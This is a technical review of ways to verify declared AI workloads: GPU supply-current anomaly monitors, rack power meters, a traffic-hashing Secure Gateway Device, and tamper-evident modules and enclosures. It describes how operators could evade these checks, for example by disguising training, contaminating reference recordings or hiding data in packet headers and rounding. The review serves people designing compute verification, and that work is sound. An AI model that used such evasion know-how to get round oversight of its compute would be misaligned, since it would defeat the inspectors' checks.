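In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a Rogowski coil around the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 NVL, an expansion card. The coil is a loop that produces a voltage when the current in the cable changes. Kimpson sampled this voltage about 200,000 times a second and recorded 62 runs, totalling 23.4 hours. The runs covered permitted work, openly run training, non-AI programs and five ways of disguising training, such as mixing it with permitted work or changing its timing.

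Gargiulo and Kulp had trained their classifier on labelled examples of training and other work. Kimpson's monitor learns only what the operator has declared, in this case idle time and the two stages of inference, in which a model reads a prompt and then generates an answer. It works in five steps:

1. An inspector records the declared work on the card that is to be monitored.
2. Software cuts the recording into five-second windows and calculates 25 features of each. The features describe the pattern of the current, regardless of its size.
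3. The software fits a model that gives high scores to windows unlike the recorded ones.
4. A second recording of declared work sets the threshold, at a score that 5% of its windows exceed.
5. During monitoring, the software scores a new window every second. It raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including disguised training, although it had learned from no examples of either. Kimpson then ran it over a day of recordings in which bursts of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, interrupted declared inference. It detected all 188 complete episodes. In 47 of them, an alarm was already on when the episode began. The median detection delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds.

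The monitor also raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The card was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm came, and performed inference for only 0.475 hours. With so little inference data, the true rate of false alarms during inference could be as high as 6.3 an hour. Even at one false alarm per card every 8.8 hours, 10,000 monitored cards would produce more than 1,100 an hour, so inspectors would need some way to filter alarms before investigating them.

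An alarm means only that the card did something unlike its declared work. When the card ran undeclared programs that had nothing to do with AI, the monitor's alarm was on 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but does not by itself establish a violation.

### The reference recording

The monitor's results depend on its reference, which consists of the two recordings of declared work. An inspector would quickly notice some faults in the reference. For example, when Kimpson left idle time out of both recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the card was idle.

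Other faults give no warning, as in another test where the first recording contained no idle time but the second did. The idle windows scored so high that they pushed up the threshold, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes without raising any alarms on declared work. An operator who secretly trained a model during the recording could make the monitor miss episodes in a similar way, and in some of Kimpson's tests a few percent of training was enough. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the card does while they record it.

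They could also test the monitor by running known training on the card. A working monitor flagged 100% of the windows from these runs, while the one with the raised threshold flagged 0.17%. This test does not catch every fault. When the second recording contained a small amount of training, the monitor still flagged openly run training but missed a hidden run, so the test runs have to resemble what the operator might hide.

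A reference also becomes less accurate over time. Kimpson built one from about four minutes of a single inference run. It wrongly flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of the same kind of work on other days. An inspector would have to record over several days to build a reference.

The experiment also used only one card and one language model, which had 168 million parameters and was tiny by current standards. The disguises did not adapt to the monitor, and they did not include the one that had worked best in earlier studies. Only the false-alarm rates and the results for the 188 episodes come from recordings that Kimpson had set aside for testing. The probe also misses any current that the card draws through its PCIe slot.

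### Comparison with earlier experiments

| | Kimpson | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Supply current | Supply current | Nine counters on the chip |
| Hardware | One H200 NVL | One H200 NVL | Nine types of NVIDIA GPU, up to eight per server |
| Samples per second | About 200,000 | About 10 million | 1 |
| Learned from | Declared work | Labelled examples | Labelled examples |
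| Main result | At least 99.9% of prohibited training windows flagged | 97% accuracy | 98.2% accuracy |
| Hardest disguise | Not tested | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an extra rule | 43% detected |
| Ways to falsify the signal | Tampering with the probe | Tampering with the probe | Software, unless hardware protects the counters |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Gargiulo and Kulp used a much wider range of models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Their detector worked almost as well after they cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, to about 39,000 samples a second, so a verification module would not need expensive laboratory equipment. At Kimpson's sampling rate, each card would produce about 35 gigabytes of raw recordings a day, but a module could calculate the 25 features on the spot and keep only about 100 bytes a second.

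Rahman and Tajdari provide the best evidence that training looks similar on different chips. They trained a classifier on eight types of GPU and tested it on the ninth, and it was more than 99% accurate whichever type they left out. It also caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several GPUs. However, NVIDIA makes all nine types, and the counters give separate readings for each chip.

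A classifier for supply current may not transfer as well. Kimpson rebuilt both Gargiulo and Kulp classifiers from their published recordings and applied them to the new recordings. One classifier mistook every window of prompt reading for training, and the other missed one hidden training run entirely. The comparison is imperfect because the two teams used different equipment and the rebuilt version reached only 91% accuracy on the original recordings.

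Learning from declared work is attractive for a universal module because the reference comes from the hardware under inspection, so nobody needs a classifier that works on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips. Inspectors could use the same probe and software everywhere and make a new reference for each type of accelerator. Nobody has yet tried this on an AMD or Huawei chip. Kimpson also did not test whether one reference would serve several cards of the same model. If each card needed its own reference, inspectors would have to spend days recording every accelerator.

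### Eight accelerators on one feed

The H200 NVL suits this method because it has its own supply cable. An HGX baseboard takes one feed for all eight of its modules, up to 6,860 watts on the H100 version. A single 700-watt module accounts for

700 ÷ 6,860 ≈ 10%

of that. The eight modules together can draw 5,600 watts, which leaves 1,260 watts for the NVLink switches and other parts, more than a whole accelerator uses. If one module's power dips by 200 watts, that is 29% of the module's maximum but only 3% of the board's.

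How much this matters depends on what the other seven modules are doing. When all eight train one model together, their power rises and falls together, so the combined signal is eight times that of one module. Unrelated fluctuations partly cancel, so their total is only about √8, or 2.8, times as large. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses the same reasoning to argue that training should stand out more clearly from the chips' own power-control noise in a large cluster. A probe on the shared feed might detect joint training more easily than a probe on one card.

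If one module trains while seven perform inference, its signal stays the same size but is harder to distinguish from the fluctuations of the other seven, so a small forbidden job could go undetected. A large one would be awkward to run this way, because a developer who used one module in each server would need eight times as many servers. The modules would also have to exchange their data through network cards, where an interlock could monitor it, instead of over NVLink.

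Sharing a feed also makes the reference harder to record. Kimpson's experiment used three kinds of declared work on one card. If eight modules share a feed and each can do any of the three, there are 45 possible mixtures, even ignoring which module does which work. Kimpson did not test one probe on several GPUs, so it is unclear how many of these mixtures a reference would need to include.

### Where a probe could go

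The nearest accessible feed differs from one design to the next:

| Hardware | Possible position | Accelerators per probe | Other parts on the same feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 NVL or Atlas 300T Pro card | The card's supply cable | 1 | None |
| HGX H100 | Baseboard input | 8 | NVLink switches |
| AMD and Intel OAM boards | Baseboard input | 8 | Management controller and other board electronics |
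| GB200 NVL72 | Output of the tray's power board | 2 or 4 | Host processors and memory |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 50-volt conductors to a Strata board | 2 | One host processor |
| Atlas 800 | Server's supply cords | 8 | Host processors and the rest of the server |
| CloudMatrix 384 | Node input, if accessible | 8 | Four host processors and seven switch chips |
| Atlas 950 | Cabinet supply | 64 | 16 host processors, switches and cooling |

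A coil also has to fit around either the positive conductors or the return conductors, but not both. Current flows in opposite directions in the two, so a coil around both would measure almost nothing. Gargiulo and Kulp put theirs around all the positive wires of the cable and left out the return wires. On a circuit board or in a board-to-board connector, the two paths often run too close together for a coil to fit around one of them. A probe therefore suits a server whose baseboard takes its power through cables or separate metal bars. An engineer would have to open each server model to find out whether it does.

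Measuring each OAM module separately would require putting the sensor in an interposer, which would cause problems with height, heat and signal loss. Baker and colleagues also expect that measuring every chip precisely may require interposers and modified servers. A probe at the baseboard input needs no interposer, and the same design could work with NVIDIA, AMD and Intel boards because their supply voltages overlap.

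In principle, the NVL72 racks allow finer readings, because a probe on the conductors to one Bianca or Strata board would cover only two accelerators. But a Strata board's accelerators and host processor share a power budget, so a shift in power between them could look like a change in the declared work or hide a real one.

Ascend hardware is the most uncertain case. The Atlas 800 can run on alternating current, which its power supplies convert to direct current before it reaches the accelerators. The power supplies probably smooth out much of the fast pattern that Kimpson's monitor uses. Model 9010 has four power supplies, so an inspector would have to measure every cord and add the readings. A probe inside the server, after the conversion, would give a cleaner signal. Huawei's service manuals or a look inside a server would show whether there is a suitable cable for the probe.

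### Meters for whole racks

A slower method may suit a rack or cabinet better. When many accelerators train a model together, they alternate between calculation, which uses a lot of power, and communication, which uses less. Each cycle lasts about a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes software that searches a meter's readings for this cycle and tracks changes in its length. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, which is far less demanding than Kimpson's probe.

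In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of observations. It still worked when training made up a fifth of the load. One module on an HGX board accounts for less than that, and a single accelerator lacks the communication phase that makes the rhythm strong. The most effective disguise hid 13% of runs for a day, but in a small training experiment it required 93% more computation to reach the same result.

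The rhythm in power draw comes from the way large models train, so the method should not depend much on who made the chips. The same meter could go on the power feed to an NVL72 rack or an Atlas 950 cabinet. But all the power readings were simulated, and the simulated inference has not been compared with real measurements. Some permitted work, such as processing large batches of prompts at regular intervals, could produce a similar rhythm and trigger false alarms.

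Data centres may install batteries or capacitors to protect the grid from the power swings of AI training. These can smooth out the swings, so a meter on the grid side could miss them. To avoid this, an inspector could place the meter between the storage and the accelerators. If the storage is inside the rack, the meter has to go inside too, where it again has to suit each maker's power layout.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated limits on hidden computation for a single A100. They leave open how to extend these limits to many accelerators behind one feed, because the operator can choose how to divide declared and hidden work among the chips. A facility meter also measures cooling and power-conversion losses, which widens the uncertainty.

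### The Secure Gateway Device

The network fibre at the edge of a data centre depends very little on which accelerators are inside. The links to the internet generally use Ethernet whether the chips come from NVIDIA or Huawei. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a Secure Gateway Device on every such link to hash the site's traffic.

The device would normally sit just inside the point where the operator decrypts incoming traffic. If the operator also encrypts its internal links, the device records the encrypted data and the operator has to keep the keys. The procedure has five steps:

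1. The operator and the verifier each supply a random number generator. Each generator commits to a number before it learns the other's, and the device combines the two. Neither side can choose the result.
2. A component called the Active Warden uses the combined numbers to overwrite the parts of each packet's header that a sender can choose freely. It also sends packets on a fixed schedule. Otherwise, the operator could hide messages in the headers or in the timing.
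3. Another processor calculates a hash of the contents of each group of packets.
4. The hashes travel to the verifier over a separate fibre, while the operator stores the original data.
5. Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared work and checks that it produces the same hashes. The verifier learns the result of the check without seeing the data.

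With passive splitters, neither side has to trust the other's processors, because a splitter only divides the light in a fibre and contains no software or electronics that someone could secretly reprogram. The operator receives a copy of every hash on its way to the verifier, recalculates the hash from its own data and confirms that nothing else is leaving on that fibre. The same method lets the verifier check that the Active Warden used the agreed random numbers.

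The operator has to store a great deal of data, but the cost is modest. Cankaya and colleagues take a site with 100,000 NVIDIA Hopper GPUs, each of which generates 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. They assume that the site sends every token separately, in a message of about 200 bytes. In a year, this adds up to

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 × 31,536,000 ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁸ bytes,

or 1,260 petabytes. Hard drives for that much data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Sending several tokens in each message would reduce the total considerably.

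Hashing packets in small groups produces more hashes to store, but a group that covered a month of traffic would force the facility to repeat a month of work for one check. Very small groups would also expose private data. If a hash covered a single token in a predictable message, the verifier could identify the token by hashing all of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens and seeing which one matched. Groups of 100 packets would prevent this.

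Nobody has built the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, using programmable chips and splitters already on the market. Stock exchanges use similar taps to record trades. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have cleaned up packet headers at 100 gigabits a second with existing network hardware.

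### Hidden work inside the site

The Secure Gateway Device targets the export of results, so a forbidden training run may never produce suspicious traffic if the model stays on the site.

The later checks provide some indirect evidence. If the operator can account for enough of the traffic, and the declared work would have kept the accelerators busy, little capacity remains for anything else. Power readings could help test this, because the gateway's records identify work that the verifier can repeat and measure. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that, on one A100, such re-runs could reduce the hidden computation that a power meter cannot rule out from 1.16 to about 0.34 of the chip's capacity. This works only if the verifier knows how fast the chip ran, which nobody can currently measure dependably from outside.

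Re-runs also depend on the chipmaker's hardware. Small rounding differences can change a model's output, which an operator could exploit to hide information in apparently normal answers. To prevent this, the secure facility has to reproduce each output exactly, so it would need the same type of accelerator as the operator or software that imitates one precisely. The gateway could be identical in both countries, but the facility behind it would have to use or imitate NVIDIA hardware for one and Ascend hardware for the other.

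The gateway must also be the only way for data to leave the site. Inspectors would have to find every outgoing cable and guard against radio signals, messages sent over power lines and people carrying out storage drives. Cankaya and colleagues assume this physical monitoring and do not explain how to provide it. They also leave incoming data largely unrestricted, because users can write whatever they like in a prompt.

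Taps on the fibres between servers would give more direct evidence of hidden training, and Cankaya and colleagues plan to describe such taps in later work. However, a single tap design would no longer fit every site. A tap on the fibres between Atlas 950 cabinets would have to decode UnifiedBus, and it would still miss the traffic among the 64 accelerators in each cabinet. In an NVL72 rack, the NVLink traffic among the 72 accelerators runs through copper, so an optical splitter cannot capture it.

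## One common core with a different adapter for each server

No attachment point suits every maker's machines, so one device could not plug into all of them. A module could still be "universal" in one of three weaker senses. All future boards could carry the same new connector, engineers could build one trusted core and mount it on a different adapter for each server design, or each side could use quite different devices that record evidence in the same format.

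| | Common connector | Common core | Common evidence format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard part | Socket, pins, power and signals | Processor, firmware, signing keys | Records, timestamps, hashes, audit procedure |
| New work for each server generation | The board's wiring behind the socket | The adapter and its signal map | Any capture device whose link or board has changed |
| Existing machines left out | All of them | Those with no space or no documented signals | None in principle, but some can supply only weak evidence |

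### A connector on every future board

A common connector would be simplest for inspectors, because the same module would fit an NVIDIA, AMD or Huawei board. The makers would have to agree on the connector, find room for it and route useful signals to it. They can align their designs when doing so saves money, as when UBB 2.0 converged with HGX so that server makers could reuse a chassis. A verification connector offers no such saving, so makers would probably include one only if an agreement required it.

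It would also arrive late. Petrie and Aarne estimate how long verification hardware built into the accelerator's chip or circuit board would take to displace older accelerators. Adding it to all leading designs might take 1–4 years. After the new generation launches, another 2.7–3.9 years would pass before the old one stopped being useful for frontier AI development. The total is

(1 to 4) + (2.7 to 3.9) = 3.7 to 7.9 years,

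counted from the day the manufacturer starts work. A start in January 2027 would therefore finish between late 2030 and late 2034. The first range is a rough guess, since NVIDIA does not publish its design schedules. The second rests on an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Ansari cites a slower estimate for on-chip mechanisms, with 18 months to 4 years of development and then 4 years of deployment. A socket is a smaller change than new circuits in a chip, which might shorten the development time but not the wait for old machines to lose their importance.

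Those machines would also remain in use. The installed computing power of NVIDIA chips grows about 2.3-fold a year. If that continued and every new chip had the hardware, the older chips' share of the total would fall to about 11% after 2.7 years (1 ÷ 2.3^2.7) and about 4% after 3.9 years. If growth slowed, their share would fall more slowly.

This delay is the main argument for retrofitting. Companies are building huge data centres between 2025 and 2030, and Petrie and Aarne expect that important AI work after 2030 may still run on that hardware. Retrofitting also depends less on the chip designers, and it could reach older accelerators in countries that may not buy NVIDIA's newest ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a retrofit would take 2–4 years if integration is easy. Even four years is about as long as a fast built-in design would take, and the retrofit would cover machines already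 in service. However, the added device needs its own supply-chain protection and is easier to separate from the accelerator.

### RunBMC

The server industry has already tried a common socket for management hardware. *RunBMC BMC daughter board I/O specification* (Shobe and Mednick, 2019) puts the BMC on a small card with a 260-pin connector of the kind used for laptop memory. Shobe and Mednick worked at Dropbox, which wanted to secure one BMC card rather than a different design in every server.

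After comparing many existing BMC circuits, Dropbox expected the connector to cover 95–99% of what servers need from a BMC. That coverage depends partly on pins whose use is not fixed. Twelve pairs of pins can serve as either two-wire buses or general-purpose signals, and another 33 pins are general-purpose only. Two boards could both follow the specification and use those pins differently, so a standard socket would still need a signal map for each board.

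RunBMC attracted suppliers. In *The RunBMC Specification has been published!*, Shobe (2019) announced that OCP had accepted the specification and thanked collaborators including Quanta, Intel and Facebook. Several exhibitors at OCP's 2019 summit showed servers that supported RunBMC. Open Compute Project's *Hyve Solutions RunBMC Management Board* page lists one card, and Advantech's *SOM-RM10* (2025) data sheet describes another for version 1.5 of the specification, so companies were still offering the format six years later.

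No company appears to have published a count of the servers that use RunBMC, and Dropbox wrote in 2019 that it might not be the first company to put RunBMC into production. Newer designs seem to favour the DC-SCM. ServeTheHome's *This is the ASPEED AST2700 Next-Gen BMC* shows ASPEED's next management chip on a DC-SCM 2.1 card, and Lenovo and NVIDIA use versions of the same module in AI servers.

Advantech's RunBMC card and the Argus DC-SCM card both use the ASPEED AST2600. The same chip works with two incompatible connectors, which modestly supports standardising the core and letting the connector vary.

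### Antmicro's core and carrier board

In 2025, the engineering company Antmicro released a DC-SCM 2.1 reference design that separates a 45 × 45 mm core module from a larger carrier board.

The core has an eight-core NXP processor and a Lattice field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic engineers can change by loading a new configuration. The processor handles fast connections such as PCIe, USB and Ethernet. The FPGA collects sensor signals, translates between the core and the server, and acts as the root of trust. Engineers solder the core to the carrier, which connects it to the server's DC-SCM slot and to external ports. Antmicro says the core can also go on management boards that do not follow the DC-SCM standard. For verification, engineers could therefore keep the core unchanged and design one carrier for NVIDIA's smaller control card and another for an expansion slot.

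The FPGA does the electrical part of the adapting. As Antmicro explained in 2026, the process has four steps:

1. A memory chip on the server's main board holds a description of that board.
2. The FPGA on the card reads the description before the main board starts up.
3. The FPGA rearranges its own signals to match those that the main board sends through the DC-SCI connector over LTPI.
4. The main board starts up.

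Engineers can also support a different server by reconfiguring the FPGAs at both ends of the link, one on the card and one on the main board.

Antmicro tested the link on an Intel main board, where the card read temperatures and controlled the fans. The link carried only two-wire buses and simple on-off signals in this test, and Antmicro had to write a new configuration for the main board's FPGA as well as its own. This is good evidence that one core can adapt to the slow signals of different servers, but the test did not include accelerators. Remapping also cannot supply a signal that the main board never sends to the connector, or make a card fit a smaller space.

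Each new server design would therefore need a signal map and a dictionary of readings, and some would need a new carrier. Antmicro sells a service that adapts the design to customers' servers, which suggests that the work is routine but not automatic.

Both boards are open hardware, so experts from two rival states could study every connection, but they could not study the inside of the NXP and Lattice chips in the same way. An earlier project went further towards an open processor. The Linux Foundation's *OpenPOWER Foundation to showcase LibreBMC, a fully open-source POWER-based BMC* (2022) announced a demonstration of a management controller with no proprietary design. Even with such a controller, the states would have to trust whoever manufactured the chip.

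Antmicro's core offers a partial way around this problem because its size and contacts follow an industry standard called OSM-L. Each state could use its own chips to build a core that fits the same carrier. A carrier with room for two cores could hold one from each state, and inspectors could compare the two cores' records.

### A shared evidence format

States that cannot agree on a common core could still agree on its output. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system that separates capturing evidence from evaluating it. As with the Secure Gateway Device, the verifier receives only hashes and later has a random sample of them checked against the operator's stored data in a secure environment.

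The capture devices can differ as long as their records have the same form. Cankaya's system uses network taps by default, with optional memory checks. Several devices from separate supply chains could also hash the same data and compare results.

A common format does not determine how much a record reveals, though. Cankaya argues that totals, such as the number of operations in a training run or the share of computing spent on training, are too coarse to expose covert AI development. The records should instead identify each run of a model by its inputs and outputs, perhaps with hashes of intermediate results. Inspectors could then check compliance with new rules without installing new hardware.

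Suppose one state's servers supply such records and the other's supply only power readings for a whole cabinet. Both sets could be correctly formatted and signed, yet the second state would be inspected much less strictly. A common device was meant to prevent complaints about such unequal treatment. An agreement would have to specify the minimum information the records must contain, and a server that could not supply it would need better equipment or have to stay off.

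### Tying a module to its accelerators

A module can sign only the data it receives, so inspectors need to know that the module is still connected to the accelerators they checked. In flexHEG, the Secure Enclosure provides this assurance.

Petrie and Aarne describe a module that derives its signing key from its enclosure. The enclosure wall contains a conductive mesh with slight electrical irregularities that no manufacturer could copy exactly. The module measures the mesh and calculates its key from the result. Opening the wall changes the mesh, so the module can no longer produce valid signatures. This method needs no battery, but generating the key may take seconds. Active sensors respond in milliseconds but need a battery when the power is off.

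Simpler seals and cameras, like those used to monitor nuclear material, might be enough for verification. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to AI data centres would take 2–10 person-years, with usable results in one to three years. At least one company, TamperSec, is developing physical enclosures for AI hardware, according to a recruitment post by jonathan h.

The enclosure could surround a single chip, a board, a tray or a whole rack. A small enclosure protects signals close to their source, but it has to fit the particular accelerator, and any sensitive data that leaves it needs encryption. A rack-sized enclosure around an NVL72 would keep all NVLink traffic inside, and engineers could size it from the published MGX rack design. However, it would have more surface to protect, and one undetected opening would expose 72 accelerators.

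Some security plans already treat the rack as a boundary. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for shielded racks around systems that process protected models. The shielding is meant to contain radio emissions, so it would not by itself show that someone had opened the rack door. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending the boundary to a whole data centre, with security cameras that outside parties could access.

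### Cooling

Heat is the main difficulty for a small enclosure. A wall between a chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. The temperature difference across it is the chip's power multiplied by the wall's thermal resistance. For a 1,200-watt B200 and a resistance of only 0.01 °C per watt, that is

1,200 × 0.01 = 12 °C.

An enclosure around both the chip and its cooler avoids this penalty but has to let the heat out, so in an air-cooled server, air must flow through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks any straight line of sight to the inside, with radio measurements to check that nobody has disturbed it. The foam would probably obstruct the airflow somewhat, so the fans would have to work harder.

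Liquid cooling needs much smaller openings in the enclosure than air cooling, because only the pipes cross the wall. Alternatively, the liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. A fanless Vera Rubin tray should therefore be easier to enclose than an air-cooled server with eight accelerators. Huawei's Atlas 950 cabinet uses both liquid and air, so its enclosure would have to accommodate both.

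### Repairs

Every repair inside the boundary means opening the enclosure, and large AI systems fail often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, which suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones, so there were at most 466 × 0.78, or about 363, such faults. This gives a rate of up to

363 ÷ (16,000 × 54 ÷ 365) ≈ 0.15 faults per accelerator per year.

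| Boundary | Accelerators inside | Hardware faults per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chip or single-accelerator module | 1 | 0.15 |
| NVL72 tray | 4 | 0.6 |
| Eight-accelerator server | 8 | 1.2 |
| NVL72 rack | 72 | 11 |

The rate is only a rough guide for other machines. Some of the faults would not require opening an enclosure, because a restart would clear them or the broken part would be outside it. But technicians also do maintenance that never interrupts a training run.

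At a site with 100,000 accelerators, the same rate gives about 42 faults a day. Enclosure size does not change that number, but each repair to a larger enclosure exposes more accelerators and gives inspectors more to recheck. Sealing each tray as a unit is a reasonable compromise, since technicians could replace the whole tray and repair it later under supervision.

The operator could instead put spare accelerators inside the enclosure and leave failed ones in place. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be easier in an NVL72, where central switches connect all the accelerators, than in Google's systems, where each chip passes data to its neighbours. If every fault were permanent, an NVL72 rack sealed for a year would need about 11 spares, or 15% more accelerators. The number actually needed should be lower, but even a third as many spares would exceed Petrie and Aarne's ordinary cost limit of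 1–2%.

### Modules for 100,000 accelerators

The boundary also determines how many modules a site needs. Cankaya wants a retrofit to cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the price of the hardware it monitors. At Baker and colleagues' price of $30,000 per accelerator, 100,000 accelerators cost $3 billion, so the 1% target would limit the retrofit to $30 million.

| One module for each | Modules needed | Budget per module at 1% |
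|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | 100,000 | $300 |
| Four-accelerator NVL72 tray | 25,000 | $1,200 |
| Eight-accelerator server | 12,500 | $2,400 |

The budget has to cover the core, adapter, enclosure and installation. It would be very tight with an interposer at every accelerator, so a management card in every server is more plausible. But a module that covers eight accelerators may be unable to tell them apart, and if it fails, all eight go unmonitored.

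Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, about 200 times as many as a site of this size has. Even at one module for every eight chips, covering them all would take about 2.5 million modules.

### The adapter as a weak point

Critics of a common core can object that every adapter needs expert review and adds another place where someone could falsify signals. The core would sign whatever the adapter delivered, so its own security would not prevent this. One badly designed adapter could undermine the evidence from every server that used it.

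Antmicro's carrier shows that an adapter can need many parts. The core lacks the DisplayPort output that the DC-SCM standard calls for, so Antmicro added a converter chip. The carrier also has its own network chip, USB converter and flash memory. A verification carrier could omit the video output and much else, but readings sent over LTPI would still pass through the FPGA on the server's main board, which is outside the verifier's card.

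The best reply is that a common connector has the same weakness, because its signals would depend on the wiring of each maker's board, which is far harder to examine than a small adapter with a published design. Engineers can limit many adapters to connectors, wires and simple sensors, and put them inside the enclosure. The core would hold all the keys and make all the decisions. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet such devices and that inspectors routinely examine a random sample of their enclosures.

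Sampling keeps the routine work manageable. If someone had altered 1% of a site's adapters, a random sample of *n* would include at least one of them with a probability of about

1 − 0.99^*n*,

which reaches 95% at *n* = 300, whether the site has 12,500 adapters or 100,000. This assumes that an inspector would recognise an altered adapter on sight, which is realistic for a few wires and a sensor but not for a complex chip. More adapter designs would add to the initial review but hardly to these inspections.

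Cankaya adds that a state cheating in secret must fool every independent check each time, while inspectors need to catch it only once. Comparing the module's readings with data from a separate power sensor or network tap would make a false signal harder to sustain. But more adapters would also cause more accidental errors, such as a signal map that assigns a reading to the wrong accelerator. The parties would need to agree on a procedure for determining whether each mismatch came from a fault or from cheating.

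This reply is convincing for adapters that measure current or carry slow management signals. It is much weaker for an interposer that must receive and resend an accelerator's data at full speed, because the chips that do this could be as hard to inspect as the core.
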